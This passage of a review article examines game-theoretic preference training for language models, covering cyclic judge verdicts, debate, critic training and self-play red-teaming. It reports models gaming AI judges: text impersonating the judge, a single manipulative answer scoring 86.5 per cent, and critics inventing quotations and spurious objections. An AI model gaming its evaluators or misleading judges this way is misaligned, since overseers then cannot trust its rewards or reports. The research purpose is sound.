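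Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares the answers of two models. They took answers from three models, had a judge compare each pair in both orders, and averaged the verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0 per cent of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5 per cent when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 21 to 23 per cent in every case.

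A judge that tossed a coin for each pair among three answers would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is not far below that. Xu and colleagues suspect that it can't tell the answers apart, so biases such as favouring the answer in one position decide its verdicts. If so, a game that preserved these cycles would preserve the judge's errors.

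The rate of cycles varies a good deal between judges and methods. On questions that need long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) found cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found a rate of only 2.0 per cent for GPT-4o by having it grade each pair on a five-point scale and taking the mean of its distribution over grades.

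Some training methods sample eight responses per prompt, which form 56 groups of three. Even if only 5 per cent of these groups are cyclic, a prompt has about three cycles on average. This fits the theorem of Liu and colleagues that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. But these cycles affect the equilibrium only when there is no Condorcet winner.

Some cycles may reflect more than noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a language model ranks options by different orderings on different occasions, each consistent in itself. Pooling its choices can then produce a cycle, as can pooling the votes of people who disagree. A mixed equilibrium has the same justification for such a judge as for a divided population.

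Human data often can't show whether people's preferences form cycles. Jahan and colleagues collected 1.3 million human comparisons, but most of their source material comes from discussion sites, where the "preferred" answer is a later comment with a higher vote score. Because these comparisons rank comments by a number, they can't form a cycle, even if individual readers' preferences do.

### Human votes in Chatbot Arena

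On Chatbot Arena, users vote directly between the answers of two models. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tests whether any set of scores could explain these votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a vote equal a difference between two scores, so they must cancel around any loop:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} + \log\frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)} + \log\frac{P(C \succ A)}{P(A \succ C)} = 0$$

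Xing proves that scores can fit exactly if and only if every such sum is zero. In the Arena votes, the sums differ from zero by more than sampling noise can explain.

Xing's result shows that a reward model must get some probabilities wrong, which is weaker than showing that majority preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example, where A beats B and C 55 per cent of the time and B beats C 95 per cent of the time, the sum is 2.94, but there is no cycle because A is a Condorcet winner.

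Xing attributes the misfit to limited attention. Most readers miss a serious but subtle error, so the vote is nearly even, while an equally serious but obvious error produces a lopsided vote. Because attention varies between pairs, no single score for each answer fits all the votes. A preference model can fit them, but it then also learns what people overlook. Xing proves that it is impossible to tell from votes alone what people value and what they merely notice, so switching from a reward model to a game doesn't solve the problem.

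*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds a more specific misfit in 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as the fitted Bradley-Terry scores imply, and votes between different models from one lab are 1.12 times as decisive. The proposed reason is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Preference training usually compares responses from the same policy, so it may face the same problem. However, correcting for this barely changes the leaderboard's order, so the error is mostly in the margins between models.

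A smaller Arena dataset also has a clear winner. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beats every other selected model more than half the time, although the win rates as a whole don't follow a total order. If these models were the actions in a preference game without a KL penalty, both players would always choose GPT-4 at equilibrium.

All these Arena results average over prompts, whereas a language model's policy can differ from prompt to prompt. Averaging can hide cycles. Xu and colleagues, for example, found none among 20 models once they averaged over instructions. Averaging can also create cycles if different models do better on different kinds of prompt. To measure how often human preferences are cyclic on a single prompt, many people would have to compare the same three responses.

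### Do preference models predict choices better?

Preference models tend to predict choices slightly better than reward models. In the summarisation study by Munos and colleagues, the difference was about two percentage points. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a more direct comparison by Ye and colleagues, who trained both kinds of model from the same base model on the same data. For each base model they tried, the preference model did better on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses.

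Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combine the two approaches. Their model gives each response $y_i$ both a score $r(y_i)$ and a vector $v_i$, and computes the log-odds that the first response wins as

$$s(y_1, y_2) = r(y_1) - r(y_2) + v_1^{\top} W v_2, \qquad W^{\top} = -W$$

The scores capture a consistent ranking, and the last term can represent cycles. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of $s$, so the two win probabilities always add up to 1 and the model can't favour a response because of its position. The model also needs to process each response only once, whereas a model that reads two responses together has to process every pair.

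On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, this model did better than both a Bradley-Terry model and an earlier model that has only the last term. With Gemma-2B-it as the base, the gain was 1.23 per cent. Huang and colleagues highlight its results on ties, where several responses are about equally good. Handling ties better is useful, but it doesn't show that cycles are common.

A reward model can outperform a Bradley-Terry model without comparing responses in pairs. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that models trained by regression on ratings beat Bradley-Terry models trained on preferences by a large margin. Both kinds were trained on the same HelpSteer2 responses, and both give each response a single score.

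Jahan and colleagues trained a logistic regression, in effect a very simple reward model, on the differences between two answers' scores for nine qualities, such as completeness and coherence. It matched human choices 68.3 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, which read both answers together and so could represent cyclic preferences, matched them 69.4 per cent of the time. On this data, being able to represent cycles brings at most a small gain in accuracy.

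### The summarisation study

In the first experiment with preference games for language models, Munos and colleagues compared 14 policies on a summarisation task. Another language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged every pair. The table gives some of the win rates, in per cent.

| Policy | Against the initial model | Against the RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0 | 50.0 |
| Best Nash-MD policy | 98.2 | 59.8 |
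| Pure self-play | 98.3 | 48.9 |
| Best response to the initial model | 94.3 | 14.8 |

The last policy trained only against the fixed initial model, and beat it 94 per cent of the time but lost badly to the RLHF policy. One possible reason is that once nearly all responses beat the opponent, good and excellent ones earn similar rewards. An opponent that improves during training avoids this problem, whether or not there are cycles in the preferences.

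The best Nash-MD policy beat all 13 others, and its closest rival won 47 per cent of the time. No rival should win more than half the time against an equilibrium policy. The result is weak evidence that this policy meets that standard, because nobody trained a rival specifically to beat it. The policy also came from the best of six Nash-MD settings, whose win rates against RLHF ranged from 28.4 to 59.8 per cent.

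Munos and colleagues warn that a fair comparison with RLHF is difficult. The game used a preference model and the baseline used a reward model, so a difference in quality between the two models could explain the result. They also didn't tune each method thoroughly. They say they aimed to show how to implement the game, not that it was superior.

### A re-implementation of DNO

Later work mostly reports results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also gives a *length-controlled* win rate, adjusted by regression. Early scores were high. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.9 to 38.8 per cent, and Tsai and colleagues report that INPO raised another version of Llama 3 8B to 42.6 per cent.

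Tsai and colleagues tested whether DNO's results would hold for other models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 for three rounds, using a different third of the prompts in each. For each prompt, the current policy generated five answers and GPT-4o generated a sixth. GPT-4o's ratings of all six were used to choose the training pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge.

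| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.7 | 6.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.7 | 5.4 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0 | 7.1 |
| DNO, one round | 39.0 | 9.9 |
| DNO, two rounds | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| DNO, three rounds | 45.3 | 18.4 |
| DNO, three rounds, with an open-weight model as annotator | 40.1 | 16.3 |
| A larger model from the same family | 41.4 | 23.1 |

With open-weight annotators, Llama kept 62 per cent of the gain (using Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) and Mistral kept 82 per cent (using Mistral Large 2). SPPO and online DPO, which labels new pairs of responses during training, both left Llama slightly below its original score. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because they had barely tuned either method.

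They also removed parts of the DNO procedure one at a time, using Llama. These runs used a different configuration from the main experiment, so the full procedure scores slightly lower here.

| | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always counts as better | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |
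| Only pairs in which the teacher's answer has the higher rating | 38.0 | 38.6 | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0 | 41.6 | 2,489 |

Without GPT-4o's answers, Llama's length-controlled win rate rises 5.3 points over the original model instead of 12.2. The resulting score is no better than the 37.0 per cent from DPO on a fixed dataset, which uses no fresh samples. Increasing the number of fresh samples from one to seven per prompt made little difference, with scores between 43.9 and 46.0 per cent. But the data and the amount of training varied between these runs, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gain comes from GPT-4o's answers and how much from fresh samples. Removing GPT-4o's answers also lowers the ordinary win rate, however, by less than one point.

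None of these runs isolates the contribution of the game, because the practical version of DNO has few game-specific parts to remove. One could describe it as repeated DPO with a teacher, without mentioning an equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues say two controls are missing: DPO on the fixed dataset with the same amount of training as the ablations, and DPO on the first round's pairs with a matched number of updates. The second would show whether collecting new samples in each round helps.

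Every result comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Implementation details seem to matter a great deal. A separate set of runs, with its own scripts and a cap on training steps, scored 37.7 per cent, 6.2 points below the full procedure, even though both used the same minimum gap in ratings. That difference is as large as some of the effects in the table. Switching between two learning rates changed win rates against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, by 5 to 10 points.

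### When the judge also trains the model

In the main runs, GPT-4o wrote the teacher answers, rated the responses, served as the opponent and judged the final contest. A model could therefore score better by learning to write like GPT-4o without becoming more useful. Li and colleagues, cited by Tsai and colleagues, measured *preference leakage*, a judge's tendency to favour models trained on data from a related model. The average leakage score was about 24 per cent when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and about 3 to 9 per cent when two models from the same family did so. These figures come from other experiments, so they can't be subtracted from the DNO results.

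The runs with open-weight annotators are inconclusive. Llama's gain falls from 13.6 to 8.4 points when an open-weight model replaces GPT-4o as annotator. This could mean that the new annotator gives worse ratings or that the trained model sounds less like the judge, which is still GPT-4o.

This is a general problem for methods that maximise a judged win rate. If the training judge and the test judge share a bias, the model learns to exploit it and scores higher on the benchmark. The best-known example is a bias towards longer answers. In the main DNO runs, average answer length grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. Jahan and colleagues found that when GPT-4o disagreed with people about which answer was better, it chose the longer one in 248 of 419 cases. Length control is meant to correct for this, but Tsai and colleagues haven't checked that the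 correction works for such long answers.

High benchmark scores don't guarantee good answers. Tsai and colleagues report that Zheng and colleagues wrote a single text designed to manipulate the judge and submitted it as the answer to every instruction. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, far above any of the trained models discussed here. A high win rate alone therefore can't rule out that a trained model is exploiting the judge, though this result doesn't show that any of them do. Stronger optimisation against a judge makes this more of a concern. Reward-based training has the same weakness when an AI judge evaluates the result.

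Even with a perfect judge, these benchmarks would not fully test the theory, because AlpacaEval measures the win rate against one fixed opponent, and the best policy for that test may lose to other opponents. In the summarisation study, RLHF did slightly better than the best Nash-MD policy against the initial model but lost when the two played each other.

Xu and colleagues likewise find that the choice of opponent changes how AlpacaEval ranks models. They recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results, which raised the Spearman rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent. So a single score for each model can be a useful summary even when some verdicts are cyclic.

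### Overconfident verdicts on similar answers

A preference game can also go wrong when its judge is overconfident. Chen and colleagues found that PairRM, a small preference model that SPPO uses to compare responses, often gives extreme win probabilities to pairs of answers with almost the same meaning. SPPO treats these probabilities as exact targets, so it pushes the policy hard towards one wording and away from another without good reason.

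Their method, S-SPPO, moves the target towards one half when the answers are similar. For a pair of answers, the corrected probability is

$$P_c(y \succ y') = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\big(P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12\big)$$

Here $S$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, computed by a separate model. If PairRM gives an answer a win probability of 0.9 and the similarity is 0.95, the corrected probability is 0.52. The game remains constant-sum because swapping the two answers doesn't change $S$. Another loss term pushes the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart, so that the policy can still distinguish them.

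After three rounds with Llama 3 8B, S-SPPO had a length-controlled win rate of 41.0 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 38.8 for SPPO. Between the first round and the third, SPPO's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, fell from 31.0 to 29.8, while S-SPPO's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. Chen and colleagues call SPPO's decline a severe collapse, but that is too strong, because Arena-Hard has only 500 queries and so each score has a standard error of about two points. The evidence that PairRM is overconfident is more convincing than the evidence that its overconfidence ruins training.

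Similarity in meaning also doesn't reliably indicate how decisive a preference should be. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem may differ only in the one digit that makes one of them wrong. The Arena finding that people vote more decisively between near-copies than the near-copies' scores imply also supports this. S-SPPO may therefore discard some real preferences along with the noise.

### Comparisons with equal data

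Chen and colleagues' tables include a comparison that nearly isolates the effect of the loss. Three methods train Mistral 7B on the same prompts, generating and comparing responses in the same way. The methods are iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh samples; iterative IPO, whose loss fits preferences directly without the Bradley-Terry assumption; and SPPO. The table gives their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

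| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| SPPO | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |

SPPO leads iterative DPO by 6.2 points after three rounds. Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption can't be the whole explanation, because IPO drops it too and does worst. The size of the lead depends on how well the baseline is implemented. Snorkel, a separately trained model that also went through three rounds of iterative DPO with PairRM, scored 26.4 per cent, only 2.1 points behind SPPO.

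Zhang and colleagues compare more methods, including their own ONPO, which adds an optimistic update to INPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and, for Mistral, the average score on six fixed-answer tests in subjects such as science and arithmetic.

| | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral 7B, six fixed-answer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3 | 32.0 | 54.3 |
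| SPPO | 38.5 | 33.1 | 55.1 |
| INPO | 44.2 | 35.3 | 54.4 |
| ONPO | 48.6 | 42.8 | 55.4 |

The game-based methods lead on AlpacaEval by 1 to 20 points for both models, but their lead is less consistent on other tests. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades conversations from 1 to 10, iterative DPO scored 8.34 with Llama, above SPPO's 8.23 and INPO's 8.28. On the fixed-answer tests, all four methods are within about a point of the original Mistral model's 54.6. Zhang and colleagues included these tests only to check that training did no harm, since such abilities come mostly from earlier training. ONPO solves two minimisation problems per round and INPO solves one, so the two methods don't use equal compute.

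These comparisons suggest that losses derived from the game can beat iterative DPO when an AI judge does the scoring, but they don't show that a preference game beats a reward model given the same resources. To test that, researchers would have to train a reward model and a preference model of the same size on the same human comparisons, then optimise a policy against each with equal numbers of samples and updates and equally careful tuning. They would also have to run each method several times, have people judge the answers, and train new rivals to beat each finished policy. None of the experiments described here does all of this.

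## What does a zero-sum reward make the opponent want?

If one player's reward is the negative of another's, the first player gains from anything that lowers the other's score. Here, a model "wants" whatever behaviour its reward reinforces. Suppose one model answers questions and earns 0.9 on average, while an opponent writes the questions and earns −0.9. Hard but fair questions that cut the answering model's average to 0.4 raise the opponent's average by 0.5, and they teach the answering model something useful. Questions that are missing a crucial word, or whose correct answers the judge marks wrong, can raise the opponent's reward just as much but teach the answering model nothing useful.

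Preference games largely avoid this problem because the opponent is a copy of the policy with the same task. It can't alter the prompt or the policy's answer, so it can lower the policy's win rate only by writing an answer the judge prefers, which is what the developer is trying to train. The judge's mistakes still matter, but they reward both copies for the same behavior. When the players have different roles, one can hurt the other without doing anything useful.

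### Debate

A person may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is right. To address this, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose that two models each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Each model's reward is its probability of winning, so the game is constant-sum.

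"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater has a reason to reveal what the other left out. If they shared a bonus for agreeing, both might do better by never mentioning the passport.

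The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium. Neither has to defend a falsehood, because the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

A debate can also settle questions that the judge couldn't answer alone. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below $2^{20}$, which is about a million. The first debater states the total and the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the other counts is wrong too, and the second debater picks a half whose count is wrong. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A debater who starts with a false total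 loses to an opponent that always picks a half with a wrong count, and the judge only has to do some addition and one primality test.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with an argument from complexity theory. Suppose the judge can only run computations whose length is polynomial in the length of the question. It can settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking one model's answer. If two models debate optimally before it, in a debate of polynomial length, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP and is widely believed to be much larger.

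### What debate assumes about the judge

The argument assumes that both debaters play optimally, which can be very hard. In the example, the second debater has to know the number of primes in every range. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the original framework assumes the honest side can simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. They design debates in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

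The judge also has to be right about the last step. A debater's reward depends on the verdict, so training favours false rebuttals if they convince the judge more often than true ones. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion.

Their first experiment used an image classifier as the judge. An honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier saw only the six pixels they revealed. It was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent when it saw six random pixels. The liar therefore won on about one image in nine, mostly by passing the digit off as an 8 or a 9.

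In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one assigned to defend a true statement and the other a false one. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one side and answered questions.

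The 57.6 per cent is also the honest debater's win rate, so the liar still won 42.4 per cent of the time. A debater who could choose a side in this experiment would have won somewhat more often by choosing the honest one. Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so the accuracy of AI judges matters too. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although the drop falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

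### Training a critic

The latest training experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), changes the roles. A generator solves a mathematics problem, and a critic then comments on the solution. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward $r$ is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is $1 - r$.

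This critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, whereas a debater may agree with its opponent. The critic does best by exposing the error when the solution is wrong, but can gain only by misleading the judge when it is right. By the end of training the generator is right about three-quarters of the time, so on most problems the critic has no honest way to win.

The critic's behaviour fits these incentives. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out steps the generator had skipped and to quibble about the wording of problems. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the generator of misreading the question.

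Debate still beat training without a critic. In the baseline, the generator maximised only the judge's votes and soon learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting text that impersonated it. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7 per cent. The baseline peaked at 72.6 per cent, and a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3. The stability matters more than the small two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

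The result depends on limiting what the critic can do. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's comments grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50 to 150 words and deducted reward for exceeding them. They think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such limits. The penalty technically makes the game general-sum, because the generator doesn't receive what the critic loses. The limits also have a drawback, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

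In a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues also found that generator accuracy rose, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections. The 2026 paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* finds that debate improves reward labels if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge can use the critic's arguments.

Rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict would remove the incentive to mislead. Kenton and colleagues tried this using the answer key and found that the critic learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. The method also can't be used on questions without an answer key, where debate would be most useful.

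### An attacker and a defender

In safety training, the opponent writes the prompt. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which an attacker rewrites a harmful or benign request and a defender answers the new version. A classifier then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

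The defender gains $h$ if its response is harmless and loses $h$ if it isn't. It also gains $f$ if it was right to refuse or answer, and loses $f$ if it was wrong. The table gives the defender's total for each outcome, and the attacker receives the negative of that total.

| | Defender refuses | Defender answers harmlessly | Defender answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | $h + f$ | $h - f$ | $-h - f$ |
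| Benign prompt | $h - f$ | $h + f$ | $-h + f$ |

If the reward covered only harm, the defender could earn the maximum by refusing everything. The refusal term rewards the attacker for provoking needless refusals, which helps keep the defender useful.

### Why no prompt should beat the defender

The paper proves a safety guarantee for a simpler version of this game. A reward model gives the defender −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, with a refusal worth 0. Let $r(y, \pi_D)$ be the average score of the defender's policy $\pi_D$ on prompt $y$, and let $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ be the average of $r$ over the prompts that the attacker's policy $\pi_A$ produces. The theorem is that at any equilibrium $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$, the defender's average score $r(y, \pi_D^*)$ is at least zero on every possible prompt $y$.

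The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would guarantee it a score of zero. At equilibrium it can't gain by switching, so

$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi_A^*, \text{always refuse}) \;=\; 0$$

The attacker could switch to always sending one particular prompt $y$. It can't gain by switching either, and in a zero-sum game this means that the switch can't lower the defender's score:

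$$r(y, \pi_D^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\ge\; 0$$

This holds for every $y$, including prompts that the attacker never uses at equilibrium, because the attacker would switch to any prompt that gave the defender a negative score. The guarantee depends on the zero-sum reward, which gives the attacker an incentive to exploit every possible failure.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* concludes that every response is safe, which follows if the defender always gives the same response to a prompt. But a language model samples its responses, so the theorem limits only their average score. If a defender gives an excellent answer worth 1 half the time and an unsafe one worth −1 the other half, its average is still zero. At equilibrium, the defender would never do this on a prompt the attacker uses, because replacing the unsafe answer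 with a refusal would raise its score. On prompts the attacker doesn't use, answering this way doesn't lower the defender's score.

The reward in the table closes this gap. A defender that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every benign one harmlessly always earns the maximum, $h + f$. If such a policy is available, the value of the game is $h + f$, and the same two steps show that the equilibrium defender earns the maximum on every prompt, so it never gives a response that the classifier labels harmful.

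All of this depends on the classifier. If it misses some kind of harm, the defender isn't penalized for causing it and the attacker isn't rewarded for finding it. If it mistakes some harmless answers for harmful ones, the attacker is rewarded for drawing them out. The trained models also did better when scored by models that weren't used as judges in training. Across three automated attack methods, the attack success rate fell by an average of 31 per cent relative to the original models.

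### Rewards that don't cancel

The full reward in Self-RedTeam has two more terms. The first rewards or penalizes both players based on whether they follow the required output format, and the second rewards or penalizes the attacker based on whether it preserves the intent of the original request. Without the second term, an attacker could turn benign requests into harmful ones, and the defender would see too few benign prompts. These terms don't cancel between the players, so the full game is general-sum.

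*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* treats these terms as soft versions of rules about which policies are allowed. With strict rules, the remaining payoff is zero-sum, and the paper argues that the theorem applies unchanged. But the proof relies on a policy of refusing everything, which is not allowed because one of the rules forbids the defender to refuse benign requests. The proof can instead use a policy of refusing only harmful prompts, as long as the defender can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. The guarantee would also cover only attackers that follow the rules, and a real attacker has no reason to follow them.

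The experiments show why it helps to train both sides. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, because its reward doesn't favour variety while one tactic works. When the defender learned too, no tactic made up more than 30 per cent of attacks. On difficult harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, Qwen2.5-14B gave a harmful response 74 per cent of the time before training. Training against fixed prompts reduced this to 51 per cent, and self-play reduced it to 37 per cent. Both methods included the same supplementary training on ordinary conversations. The defender is therefore still far from the equilibrium in the theorem.

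### Should an attacker gain from gibberish?

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's job too easy. A good defender helps with benign requests and deflects harmful ones by offering safe, related information. A defender that responds with gibberish does neither, so it gets a low score and a zero-sum attacker gets a high one. The attacker can then succeed by confusing the defender, which teaches the defender little about recognising harmful requests.

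The objection only partly applies to Self-RedTeam. Suppose the classifier labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. The defender then earns the maximum reward, $h + f$, for answering a benign prompt with gibberish, so the attacker has no reason to provoke it. On a harmful prompt, gibberish earns the defender $h - f$ instead of the $h + f$ it would get for refusing, so the attacker gains. The objection is stronger for a judge that grades the quality of each answer or deflection.

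The alternative, AdvGame, rewards the defender for deflecting harmful requests and complying with benign ones, and rewards the attacker when the defender does the opposite. To win, the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and gibberish helps neither player. A separate check stops the attacker from winning by changing the request's meaning.

An attacker with swapped rewards would ignore prompts that produce only gibberish, so the theorem's step where the attacker moves to any low-scoring prompt no longer holds. But the defender's best policy doesn't depend on the attacker. As Paulus and colleagues point out, the defender sees the prompt before it answers, so each prompt is a separate problem. The attacker's reward matters because it determines which prompts the defender trains on.

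AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam in most tests. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B on three test sets, so lower is better.

| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker trained only to follow the format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
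| AdvGame, judge scores one response at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, no averaging of past models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways besides the attacker's reward. It uses separate models for the two roles, a judge that compares two responses, and a moving average of past models to generate the training data. Without the moving average, AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three test sets. With an attacker that never learns to win, AdvGame keeps nearly all of its advantage over Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and most of it on the others. The swapped rewards may help, but judging by these results, the other changes seem to matter more.

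The improvement came with lower compliance on benign prompts. AdvGame's Qwen model complied with 94.4 per cent of benign WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 98.4 per cent for Self-RedTeam and 100 per cent for the original model. With Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam was safer than AdvGame on DAN, scoring 32.3 per cent against 42.0 per cent (lower is safer).

### Paying for the solver's failures

A model can also write its own training questions. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both a challenger that writes instructions and a solver that follows them. The solver answers each instruction $q$ several times, and a reward model scores the answers. The challenger's reward is $-V(q)$, where $V(q)$ is the average score.

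The challenger gets the highest reward for an instruction that nobody can follow, but such an instruction is poor for training. The solver learns by comparing each answer's score with the average for that instruction, so if every answer scores equally badly, the differences are all zero and the solver learns nothing. The published examples move toward such instructions as training continues. After 500 rounds, the example is a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it is a request for a working submarine that can dive to 100 metres on one scuba tank, and after 1,500, it is a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

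Kuba and colleagues use a KL penalty to keep the challenger from writing meaningless strings. Some runs still degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, for example, the solver took to answering most requests in Python because that scored well. They therefore added a quality score, in which the original model awards up to seven points for things like a clear instruction and a helpful response. The solver receives this score for each answer, and the challenger receives its average, $V_Q(q)$. The average rewards for an instruction are then

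$$\underbrace{V(q) + V_Q(q)}_{\text{solver}} \;+\; \underbrace{-V(q) + V_Q(q)}_{\text{challenger}} \;=\; 2\,V_Q(q)$$

The game is no longer zero-sum, because both players gain when the exchange is clear and useful. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

The benchmark results give weaker support for the change. When training started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the zero-sum version won 40.1 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons with the original model, and the version with the quality score won 40.6 per cent. That difference is well within sampling error for 805 instructions. (The original model would win a third of comparisons against itself, with the rest split between ties and losses.) When training started from a model that had already had ordinary reinforcement learning, the win rate went from 40.9 per cent to 40.0 with the zero-sum version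 and to 43.1 with the quality score. The second result is more encouraging, but the gain is still only a couple of points.

### Paying for questions of middling difficulty

Another option is to reward the challenger most for questions that the solver sometimes gets right. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares several such rewards. The R-Zero method uses $1 - 2\,|p - \tfrac12|$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate, and subtracts a penalty for repetition. The reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, which is also when a pass-or-fail score varies most between attempts.

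Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, apply the idea to programming. One model inserts a bug into working code and then tries to repair it in a second role. If a share $s$ of the repair attempts succeed, the reward for inserting the bug is

$$r(s) = \begin{cases} -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \end{cases}$$

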